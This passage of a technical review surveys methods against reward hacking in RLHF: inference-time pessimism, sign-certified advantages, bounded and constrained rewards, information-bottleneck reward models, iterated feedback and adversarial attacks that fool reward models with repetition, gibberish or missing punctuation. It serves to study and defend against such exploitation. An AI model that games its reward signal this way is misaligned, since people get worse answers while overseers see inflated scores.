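Best-of-n has no trained policy to regularise, so any pessimism must enter when it selects a response. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves how large the loss of true reward can be without it. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error over the reference policy's responses. An error on a response that the policy produces with probability p contributes only p times its square to this average, so the error can be as large as ε/√p. If p = 3/n, at least one of n draws will be that response more than 95% of the time, and its error can be as large as ε√(n/3). With ε = 0.01, that is 0.1 for n = 300 and 1 for n = 30,000.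 The paper's lower bound on the expected loss of true reward, about 0.95·ε√(n/32), also grows in proportion to √n.

This is a worst case, and it uses a different flaw for each n. If the reward model has one fixed flaw, the harm levels off once n is large enough to find that flaw reliably.

The square root has a simple source. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's average error is at most ε times the square root of its average probability ratio π(y)/π₀(y), the same coverage number as in the chi-squared results. Best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely, so its bound rises with √n. The remedy in the same paper, inference-time pessimism, keeps this ratio under control however many responses it draws. It gives each response the weight

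max(0, r̂(y) − c)/β,

where the cut-off c makes the weights average 1, and then picks a response at random in proportion to these weights. This is the optimum under a chi-squared penalty, and larger n only approximates it more accurately.

In the three-response example from the discussion of the KL penalty, where a hack has a prior probability of 0.001, best-of-n gets a true reward of 0.94 at n = 10, 0.71 at n = 100, −0.90 at n = 1,000 and −2.00 at n = 10,000. With inference-time pessimism at β = 0.2, the true reward approaches 0.93 as n grows, because the hack's share settles at 2.3%. An engineer still has to choose β, and at 0.01 the true reward would approach −0.21. The method measures uncertainty by how rare a response is under the reference policy, so it is closely related to the limits on the policy and has the same weakness against faults that the reference policy already has.

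Simpler forms of random selection have a similar effect. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used the set-up of Coste and colleagues, with 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, to test soft best-of-n, which picks a response at random but favours high scores. Where ordinary best-of-n over-optimised, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen setting reached the same peak in gold reward and then stayed almost level. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyses a selection rule that adds noise for privacy. If the proxy's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ_r and the noise has scale σ, the average error of the selected response settles at σ_r²/σ instead of growing without limit. A KL penalty with β = σ would give the same average error, so the noise restrains every choice equally, however uncertain its reward.

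### Could a small change in the reward model reverse the update?

GRPO computes an advantage for each response, which is its reward relative to the group's average. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacking often occurs because an advantage has the wrong sign, so training reinforces a bad response instead of suppressing it. They therefore measure how much the reward model would have to change to reverse each advantage's sign.

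A reward model usually computes a list of features h(y) and multiplies it by a final layer of weights w. The advantage of response j is then w·(h_j − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average features. Changing w by a vector of length τ changes this by at most τ times the length of h_j − h̄. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j. If two responses each have an advantage of 1 and their features are 2 and 10 units from the average, their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. At ε = 0.2, the first response keeps 60% of its advantage, while the second's advantage becomes −1, so training makes that response less likely. The method sets ε to reverse the sign of the advantage for a chosen fraction of responses in each batch (40% in one experiment).

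The formula is not quite pessimistic, because it takes the worst case for each update rather than for each response. If a response with unusual features had an advantage of −0.1, that advantage would also change sign, becoming 1.9 at a distance of 10. Training would then strongly reinforce an odd response that the reward model had scored slightly below average, whereas a pessimistic score would have pushed it further down.

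The experiments nevertheless gave good results. The table shows win rates against human-written reference responses, as judged by gold models. Dr.GRPO is a variant of GRPO without the extra protection, and the ensemble uses the mean-minus-variance rule. BSPO changes how the reward model trains, and AdvPO estimates uncertainty from the reward model's features and its training data.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
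|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble of three | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings and took no longer per step than Dr.GRPO. Surprisingly, the ensemble did worse than no extra protection on all four summarisation tasks. Ono and colleagues gave it three smaller members to match the other methods' total parameter count, whereas Coste and colleagues had used five full-sized members and found three too few. But larger members did not help in the one setting where Ono and colleagues tried them. They tuned every method by gold win rate, and several results, including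 four of the ensemble's six, come from a single run.

The larger a response's Δ, the more often the proxy and gold models agreed on the sign of its advantage. This result is the most relevant to the condition on u, because it tests whether the proxy is more reliable where Δ is large. During training, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's new responses stayed around 60% with SignCert-PO but fell towards 50%, which is chance, with Dr.GRPO. Even so, a small Δ shows only that the reward model's assessment is fragile. A bias towards long answers could be very robust, and the method would then rely on it.

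SignCert-PO doesn't replace the KL penalty either. In a test on summaries with Pythia 1B, gold reward collapsed with both methods when the KL coefficient was 0.001, and SignCert-PO did better at 0.005 and 0.01. Its advantage was greatest with one comparison per prompt (116,000 in total) and shrank with more data.

### Does a cautious start make later training worse?

Engineers often train a policy on a fixed set of comparisons first, then continue with reinforcement learning on its new responses. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that more conservative training in the first stage led to more hacking in the second. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at β = 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379, then continued training each version on mathematics problems. The proxy reward came from an ensemble of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and the true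 reward was the share of correct answers. Their measure of hacking damage rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

The experiment varied DPO's β, which controls how closely the policy stays to its reference. Despite the title, it did not test pessimism about the reward. Training in the second stage maximised the ensemble's mean, and the disagreement between members was used only for analysis. The experiment therefore gives no evidence against taking the ensemble's minimum or subtracting its variance.

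The design also cannot separate the effects of the two stages, because the strength of the KL penalty in the second stage was proportional to the same β used in the first. Three values in random order have a one-in-six chance of being in increasing order, so the perfect rank correlation that Sahoo and colleagues report is weak evidence, even though they give it a p-value below 0.05. They report no repeated runs, and they acknowledge that three values of β are too few to establish the shape of the relationship.

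The measure of damage is a bigger problem. It divides the proxy and true rewards by their starting values, subtracts the scaled true reward from the scaled proxy, and sums the difference over the training steps where it is positive. For most of training the difference was negative, meaning the proxy had grown less than the true reward, which is the reverse of over-optimisation. In the run with the lowest β, the difference reached −3 million, which must come from dividing by almost zero. If the first accuracy measurement was zero, for example, a later accuracy of 36% would produce that number. The run that looks safest by this measure may therefore have been the one that learned to answer the questions.

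The paper's own data only partly support the proposed explanation. According to that explanation, a high β makes the policy's responses less varied, the responses then lie further from the reward models' training data, and the reward models disagree more about them. But variety, measured as entropy, was nearly the same at all three values of β, and the proof in the appendix shows that it increases with β. The responses also moved closer to the training data as β rose. Only the disagreement changed as predicted, from 1.80 to 2.09.

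It is still plausible that staying close to a reference policy in one stage gives little protection in the next, since the reward models were trained on general chat and then used to score mathematics. A sound test would use the same KL penalty for all three versions in the second stage, repeat each run several times, report plain accuracy, and compare training on the ensemble's mean with training on its minimum.

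## Changing the form of the reward: bounds, constraints and filtered features

Pessimism requires an estimate of where the reward model is unreliable. Without such an estimate or new comparisons, engineers can still cap the score, hold each part of it at a level where it still tracks quality, or restrict which features of a response can affect it. Each change reduces the reward available from some unwanted behaviour, and training then favours whichever behaviour now earns the most. It therefore matters whether a method removes an error or only moves the exploitation to another feature.

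### Bounded rewards

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a bound from the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty. On that reading, if the reward u(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good, training at β = 1 aims for the reference policy's responses, given that they are good. If "good" means that a rater would prefer the response to some chosen reference response, the Bradley–Terry model gives

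u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the sigmoid function and r_ref is the reference response's score. Subtracting r_ref is essential, because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point and an arbitrary offset would otherwise decide which part of the curve applies.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) leave out the logarithm and train on σ(r − r_ref), the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference response. They therefore call the method Preference as Reward (PAR).

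| Score above the reference | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| 5 | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Raising the score from 5 to 50 adds 45 to the raw reward but less than 0.01 to either transformed reward. The two transforms differ most below the reference, where the log-sigmoid keeps falling almost in a straight line while the sigmoid levels off, as it does at high scores. Training with the log-sigmoid therefore gains most by improving bad responses.

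The log-sigmoid also makes small differences between very good responses almost irrelevant. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by ten, compared with the reference policy. Training on the log-sigmoid multiplies it by 1.01. A reward model is unlikely to tell two such responses apart reliably, so the larger shift would mostly amplify noise.

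In the three-response example from the discussion of the KL penalty, the dull, better and hacked responses have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 5. If the dull response is the reference, the sigmoid turns these into 0.50, 0.73 and 0.99. The true reward is then 0.71 at β = 0.1, whereas with raw scores it was at most about 0.40 for any β. Raising the hacked response's raw score from 5 to 500 only lowers the true reward to 0.70. A bound also rules out the heavy-tailed errors that a KL penalty does not protect against.

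### What a bound leaves in place

The hack still has the highest reward in this example, so the true reward falls to −0.16 at β = 0.05, and with no penalty the policy would always produce the hack. Both transforms preserve the ranking of responses to a prompt, so they don't affect best-of-n, which uses only the ranking.

A bound can't correct a wrong ranking among ordinary responses either. Suppose a reward model scores a padded answer 0.6 higher than the reference, a short answer that is equally informative. The sigmoid gives the padded answer a reward of 0.65 and the short one 0.50, so training still favours padding.

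Bounding the reward shifts the incentive from rare, extreme errors to common, mild ones. Over a hundred prompts, a policy that hacks one for 500 points gains 500 in raw reward, while a policy that pads all hundred answers for 0.6 points each gains 60. With a sigmoid reward, the gains are 0.5 and 14.6. This shift is often an improvement, because a slightly padded answer does little harm, but the reward model is as biased as before.

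### Tests of bounded rewards

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless, using reward models of 220 million parameters and a range of KL penalties. They used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, estimated from 64 responses, as the reference for helpfulness. The references for harmlessness were stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". The log-sigmoid gave higher win rates than raw scores at a given KL divergence, according to two judges.

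One judge was a larger network trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it probably shared some of their errors. It also counted a response as helpful only if it beat the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses, the same level the log-sigmoid had trained the policy to beat. The other judge, a prompted PaLM 2 model, had neither problem, so its judgements are better evidence.

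Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass over the prompts, then asked DeepSeek-V3 to compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's. The win rates below are from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, and are corrected for answer length.

| Training reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
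| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% | 1,207 |
| WARM (averaged reward-model weights) | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| ODIN (separate output for length) | 0.0% | 3,672 |

Clipping failed completely even though it bounds the reward at every step. This is probably because the bounds follow the running mean, so the upper bound rises whenever the policy's scores do and the policy can always gain more reward. A fixed bound was not enough either. When Fu and colleagues tried a sigmoid shifted to stay nearly flat at first and then rise abruptly, the policy improved slowly and later began to hack the reward. They conclude that a reward should rise steeply from the policy's starting point and level off gradually.

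The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of the bound itself. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, while a raw score has a slope of 1, so at the same KL coefficient β, the KL penalty is at least four times as strong relative to the sigmoid reward. In the same study, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw scores lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. A fairer test would tune β separately for each transform. The raw-score policy's win rate of 0.1% was also measured at the end of training, long after an engineer with a gold standard would have stopped.

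Some of PAR's benefit seems to come from numerical stability. PPO trains a critic network to predict how much reward the rest of a response will receive, and very large rewards make those predictions unstable. PAR beat raw scores with PPO and with another algorithm that uses a critic, but its effect was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. Raw scores also seem to have led to over-optimisation, because proxy reward kept rising in the raw-score run while the win rate fell.

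PAR makes it easier to decide when to stop training. The policy still had a high win rate around the time its training reward levelled off, so an engineer could stop at that plateau. Training for a second pass did not bring the reward hacking back.

### Holding each component at a threshold

Many rewards combine several goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a plain sum lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. In an example from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, one response beats its reference 90% of the time on each of two goals, while another does so 45% of the time on the first goal and 99% on the second. Their raw scores have the same sum. Adding the log-sigmoids of the scores instead is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the other, so training at β = 1 favours the balanced response by a factor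 of 1.8. If the judgements on the two goals are independent, the product is the probability that a response is good on both.

This makes extra reward on each goal less valuable but never stops it counting. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, instead set a threshold for each component, the level beyond which more of it no longer goes with higher quality. One way to write the problem is to keep the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while each component's average reward equals its threshold θᵢ. The Lagrangian is

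L(π, λ) = Σ λᵢ·(E_π[rᵢ] − θᵢ) − KL(π ‖ π₀).

The policy maximises L, and after every training batch each weight λᵢ changes by −η·(E_π[rᵢ] − θᵢ), where η is a small step size. With θᵢ = 2 and η = 0.1, an average reward of 1.5 raises the weight by 0.05, and an average of 2.4 lowers it by 0.04. If a component stays above its threshold, its weight eventually becomes negative, and training then pushes the component back down. Engineers therefore have to choose the thresholds but not the relative weights.

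For fixed weights, the best policy is π₀·exp(Σ λᵢrᵢ)/Z, the usual optimum under a KL penalty. With one reward, setting a threshold is just another way to choose β. In the three-response example, holding the average proxy reward at 0.551 gives β = 1.5 and a true reward of 0.402, the best value in the earlier table.

The method can achieve more when increases in different components stop helping at different values. Suppose training can raise two components, a and b, from zero, and the true reward is 4a − a² + 2b − b². If the weighting makes both rise at the same rate, the true reward peaks at 4.5, where a = b = 1.5. Separate thresholds of a = 2 and b = 1 give a true reward of 5.

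Finding the thresholds takes some measurements of the true reward, or of a trusted stand-in for it. An engineer could train policies with different amounts of each component, evaluate them and look for the peak. Searching one component at a time can mislead if the components overlap. If the true reward in the example also includes −ab, separate searches still give thresholds of 2 and 1, but the true reward there is only 3, while stopping at a = 2 and leaving b at zero would give 4. Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between components substantially affects where the thresholds lie. They also propose searching for all the thresholds jointly during a single training run, with a method that needs evaluation scores but no gradients. The measurements don't need to be very precise if the true reward is as flat near its peak as in the earlier best-of-n example.

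A threshold on an average does not restrict how the policy earns it. In the three-response example, a policy could also average 0.551 by producing the hack 11% of the time and the dull response otherwise, for a true reward of −0.22. The KL term discourages this, since that policy is 0.73 nats from the reference and the optimum is only 0.10 nats away. But a threshold measured in one run may be wrong in another if the policy finds a new way to earn the same component of the reward. The constraint does not correct the errors in each reward model, but it stops training from exploiting them beyond a measured point.

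### Removing features from the reward model

A more direct approach is to keep misleading features out of the score. Length is the usual target, but removing a single feature can fail badly. ODIN, one of the methods Fu and colleagues compared, trains a reward model with two outputs, only one of which correlates with length, and uses the other for reinforcement learning. The resulting policy wrote the longest answers in their table, averaging 3,672, and had a win rate of zero. The score was uncorrelated with length in the training data, but it evidently still rewarded long answers once optimisation had moved the policy away from that data. A length correction in direct preference optimisation also failed to remove over-optimisation.

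Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to filter out irrelevant features without naming them. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short list of numbers, the latent representation, and computes the score from that list alone. Training maximises

I(S; Y) − c·I(X; S | Y),

where X is the pair of responses, S their latent representations, Y the rater's choice and c a constant. The mutual information I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards features that predict the choice. The second penalises whatever else the representation retains about the text. This kind of objective is called an information bottleneck.

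Neither term can be computed exactly, so InfoRM maximises a lower bound. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the quantity is

log σ(g(s_w) − g(s_l)) − c·(K_w + K_l).

The encoder gives each latent number a mean m and a standard deviation v, and s is a random draw from these distributions. The function g turns s into a score, and K is the KL divergence between the distributions and standard normal ones. Each latent number adds ½(m² + v² − 1 − log v²) to K. A latent number that doesn't depend on the response, with m = 0 and v = 1, adds nothing. One with m = 2 and v = 0.5 adds 2.3 nats, which the loss multiplies by c, so training keeps it only if it improves the predictions by more than 2.3c.

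This filter selects features by how well they predict ratings, not by whether they are relevant. If raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time, length alone provides 0.02 nats of information about each choice; at 90%, it provides 0.37 nats. A bottleneck may discard length in the first case and keep it in the second, even if the raters only wanted the extra information that long answers tended to contain. It may also discard weak but genuine signs of quality along with weak spurious ones.

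Still, whatever the filter discards cannot earn reward, because the score depends only on the latent representation. Policies trained with InfoRM wrote considerably shorter answers than those trained with a standard reward model. InfoRM was also slightly more accurate on unfamiliar data. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points across four base models, while accuracy on familiar data barely changed for most of them.

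### A penalty on unusual representations

Miao and colleagues observed that hacked responses usually had latent representations far from those of the starting policy's responses. They measure this with the Mahalanobis distance,

D(y) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's representations. The covariance makes the distance depend on how much each feature normally varies. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and an unrelated one has 0.1, a shift of 1 counts as a distance of 1 in the first feature and 10 in the second. Their method, information bottleneck latent regularisation (IBL), subtracts γ·D(y) from the reward, where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

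Unlike a KL penalty, IBL allows new wording as long as the representation stays typical. The paper shows that IBL is a form of pessimism if the reward is linear in the latent features and the comparisons come from the starting policy. The experiments did not meet the second condition, because the starting policies learned from ShareGPT conversations and the comparisons came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

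The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's responses to those of a policy trained with a standard reward model and a KL penalty. Each cell gives the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

| Base model | InfoRM, helpfulness | InfoRM, harmlessness | InfoRM with IBL, helpfulness | InfoRM with IBL, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.4 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 66.3 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
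| Mistral 7B | 70.5 / 9.1 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 76.1 / 8.8 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.1 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 64.8 / 11.3 | 33.9 / 27.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 71.2 / 6.9 | 42.1 / 18.8 |

Harmlessness prompts are the harder test because hacking was more common on them. The filter alone won on two models and lost on two, and its win rate against the starting policy still declined late in training. Combined with IBL, the filter led on all four models.

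A badly chosen KL penalty may partly explain the large leads on helpfulness. With Llama 3, InfoRM beat the standard reward model by 40.5% to 20.1% when neither used a penalty, and by 63.1% to 12.1% when the standard model had one. The penalty apparently made the policy trained with the standard model less helpful, so it was probably too strong for helpfulness prompts. When both policies were trained with InfoRM, IBL beat a KL penalty by 34 to 46 points on helpfulness but by only 4 to 6 on harmlessness.

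The distance can also serve as a warning of hacking. Miao and colleagues calculate the share of responses that lie further out than 99% of the starting policy's responses would be expected to, and this share rose sharply as hacking began. GPT-4 labelled responses as hacked if they were excessively cautious, off target, verbose or repetitive, so it might have missed less familiar hacks. The pattern appeared only in InfoRM's representations, and outliers in a standard reward model's representations did not reliably indicate hacking.

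IBL can't detect a bad response whose representation looks typical, and it penalises an excellent response that looks unlike anything the starting policy produced. Like a KL penalty, it therefore protects poorly against faults the starting policy already has.

### Non-negative reward factors

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* restricts the structure of the score instead of the amount of information behind it. The reward is

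r(y) = θ(y)ᵀΦ,

where θ(y) lists how strongly a response activates each of about a thousand factors, and Φ gives each factor's weight for all responses. None of these numbers can be negative, and the model's prior favours values near zero. If a response activates three factors at 2, 0 and 3 and their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0, its reward is 2. The third factor earns nothing however strongly the policy activates it.

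The model treats both θ and Φ as uncertain. Training maximises

E[log σ(r_w − r_l)] − η·(KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ)) + KL(q(Φ) ‖ p(Φ))),

where p is the prior, q is the learned distribution and η was usually 10⁻⁵. As with InfoRM, the first term rewards accurate predictions and the rest charges for departing from a default. The extra computation is small, adding 1.3% to the training time of an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

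On RewardBench, the method beat an ordinary Bradley–Terry model in all four combinations of two base models and two amounts of data. Its scores were close to InfoRM's, 0.5 to 1.3 points higher in three cases and 1.2 points lower in the fourth. Its advantage was clearest with little data. Trained on 1,000 comparisons, it was about as accurate as the ordinary model trained on 20,000.

The results after reinforcement learning are weaker than the paper claims. It reports average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over two starting models on eight benchmarks, but the individual scores in its table give gains of about 7.5 and 0.2. TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, accounts for most of the first model's gain. For the second model, four of the five other reward models in the comparison gave higher averages. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the trained version of the first model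 51% of the time and the untrained version 31%. None of these results compares the method with a KL penalty, so they can't show which protects better against over-optimisation.

A test on RM-Bench gives the most direct evidence on whether filtering removes errors. In the benchmark's hard subset, the worse response in each pair is longer and better formatted. The correlation between score and length was 0.488 for the ordinary reward model and 0.123 for the non-negative one. Accuracy rose only from 33.6% to about 36%, when guessing would give 50%, so features other than length must still be causing errors. Formatting is an obvious candidate.

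Engineers can at least inspect the factors. GPT-5 described the most heavily weighted ones, and similar themes recurred when the researchers changed the random seed, the base model or the data. These themes included safety refusals and step-by-step guidance, but also meaningless output and direct compliance with unsafe requests. If the descriptions are right, a policy might be able to exploit the reward, because a factor with a positive weight can only add to it.

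## Collecting new feedback as the policy changes

Bounds, filters and pessimistic scores all use comparisons that raters have already made. If a reward model is wrong about a kind of response that nobody has judged, these methods can limit the damage, but only a new judgement can correct the score. Engineers can collect such judgements during training by asking raters to compare responses from the current policy.

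### Why a fixed reward model goes stale

A reward model learns from the responses that raters saw, but training the policy then shifts its responses, partly towards ones that the reward model overrates. In the three-response example from the discussion of the KL penalty, the reference policy produces the hack once in a thousand responses. A thousand comparisons between its responses would include about two that compare the hack with a different response, too few to teach the reward model much. At β = 0.5 the policy produces the hack 88% of the time, and a thousand comparisons between its responses would include about 207 such pairs.

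*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports over-optimisation in agents that learned Atari games from human feedback. When the researchers collected all the feedback at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

Reward models for text can also be inaccurate on responses from a policy that their training data doesn't cover. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a reward model trained on responses from several other language models, including GPT-4 and Llama. It agreed with human assessors on only 56% of pairs of responses from the model to be improved, when guessing would give 50%. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers the repeated retraining of chat models in production, reports that reward models agreed with raters on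 about 55% to 60% of comparisons in later batches of one kind of chat data. A reward model whose training included the newest batch reached 74% on it.

### The loop and its choices

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the remedy as a loop. Each round has four steps:

1. Sample two responses to each prompt from the latest policy.
2. Ask raters which response is better.
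3. Combine the new comparisons with earlier ones and train a new reward model.
4. Choose a starting policy and optimise it against the new reward model.

Raters usually judge a large batch in each round, because updating a language model after every comparison would be too expensive.

Engineers first have to choose which responses to label. Two responses from the same policy are useful only if they differ. If the policy in the example produced the hack 99.9% of the time, only about two in a thousand pairs would again compare the hack with another response. Taking one response from the trained policy and one from the reference policy would give about 998 such pairs. The versions of the loop in *RLHF Workflow* (2024) and *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) address this by drawing each pair from two policies. *PILAF* (2025) reviews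 another approach, which prioritises the pairs whose ranking is most uncertain. This requires fewer labels, but it can miss a hack that the reward model confidently overrates.

The second choice is whether to keep old comparisons. Using only the latest batch keeps training compute constant, but an old hack could return once the data no longer contains examples of it.

The third choice is where to start the policy. Restarting from the reference policy discards any hacks along with any progress. Continuing from the latest policy keeps both. A compromise is to average the weights of the two,

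θ_start = (1 − η)·θ_previous start + η·θ_latest,

where η lies between 0 and 1.

### Early practice

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, alternated between sending large batches of summaries to labellers and retraining on all the comparisons collected so far. Each batch mixed summaries from the current policy, the starting policy and other sources. When they optimised more and more strongly against one reward model, labellers at first preferred the more optimised summaries, but the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with labellers' preferences.

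In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used their best policy to collect comparisons, retrained the reward model and then trained new policies. Reinforcement learning makes responses less varied, so they had crowdworkers talk to several versions of the policy at once.

Their controlled test held the amount of data constant. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the original dataset and another on the same number, split equally between the original data, responses chosen by best-of-n, and responses from policies trained in earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model, although the test compared only one pair of training runs.

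Bai and colleagues also show that even an up-to-date reward model is less accurate on better responses, because they are harder to tell apart. Their final reward model, trained on all the data, was right on 74% of test comparisons from the original data, 70% of those from best-of-n and 67% of those from trained policies. A fair test of whether a reward model is out of date therefore compares it with a newer one on the same pairs.

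### Four rounds against a gold model

Wolf and colleagues studied the loop using a setup modelled on Gao and colleagues' experiment. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main proxy had 70 million. The KL penalty was very weak, with β = 0.0001, and most results come from eight runs with different random seeds.

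When each round kept all comparisons and restarted the policy, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed over successive rounds. The improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. In the first round, gold reward became negative beyond a divergence of about 200 nats, but in the fourth it stayed positive beyond that point with every way of combining the data, as long as the policy restarted from the reference.

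Keeping all the data worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the latest 1,000 comparisons gave much better results in round four than in round one. Both rounds used the same amount of data, so this improvement must have come from judging newer responses. A sample of 1,000 comparisons from all the rounds did only slightly better than the latest batch, so the further advantage of keeping all the data probably came mostly from having four times as much of it.

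Averaging the scores or weights of reward models from different rounds was no better than using the newest model. With a larger proxy of 160 million parameters, ensembles did nearly as well as keeping all the data.

Results depended heavily on the policy each round started from. When each round continued from the latest policy, average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. The same data strategy with restarts improved in every round. Averaging the weights gave steady progress but did not recover the runs that had over-optimised most. A better reward model therefore does not reliably undo a hack that the policy has already learned, partly because a policy whose outputs have become less varied rarely samples anything better.

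The first round was an easy baseline to beat because its reward model was trained on only 1,000 comparisons. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, reward models trained on that few did little better than chance. The gold model provided both the labels and the final scores, so this experiment was equivalent to having labellers who are always right. The results show that the loop can bring a proxy closer to its labeller, but this helps only to the extent that the labeller's judgments are good.

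### Searching for bad responses

Waiting for the policy to find a hack means training on a faulty reward in the meantime. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for hacks deliberately. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a separate attack policy to find responses that the target reward model R₁ scores well and a second reward model R₂ scores badly. Its reward is

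R₁(y) − λ·R₂(y) if R₁(y) > T, and R₁(y) − C otherwise,

where T is the average score of the starting policy's responses to the prompt. The constant C ensures that a response below T always earns less than one above it, and λ is between 8 and 12.

Suppose λ = 10, T = 0 and both models' scores are in standard deviations. If R₁ scores a piece of gibberish at 0.5 and R₂ scores it at −2, the gibberish earns a reward of 20.5, while a good answer that both score at 1 earns −9, so the attack policy learns to write gibberish. Bukharin and colleagues keep the attacks on which the two models disagree unusually strongly and pair each with an above-average response from the starting policy. They label the attack as the worse response without asking a human, add about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

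They also attacked three leading reward models. The table shows how often each judge confirmed that the target had ranked a worse response higher.

| Reward model attacked | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The first model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the second to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human judges did not confirm roughly one in five attacks on the third model, so automatic labels for such attacks would sometimes be wrong.

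In a reinforcement learning test with real preference data, policies trained with Adv-RM kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary reward model. In another test, which used a gold model, the peak gold reward rose only slightly, so the main benefit was protection against hacking. The gold model, Llama-Nemotron, was one of the three models the attack had fooled, so it may have missed some faults. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the policy worse, probably because the attacks were too similar. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

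Disagreement between reward models is more useful as a guide here than as a penalty. Among the starting policy's responses, disagreement had almost no correlation with gold reward (−0.05), but among the attacks the correlation was −0.70. The method's main weakness is that it cannot find errors that both models share. In the example, a hack that both models score at 2 would give the attack policy a reward of −18, so training would steer the policy away from such hacks.

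### A reward model that reads the policy's hidden states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step without new labels. The reward model gets access to the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the policy computes as it processes each token. An added attention layer picks out relevant information from these states and combines it with the reward model's own features, giving the policy's information more weight as training goes on. Only this layer and the final scoring layer change, so the updates take little compute.

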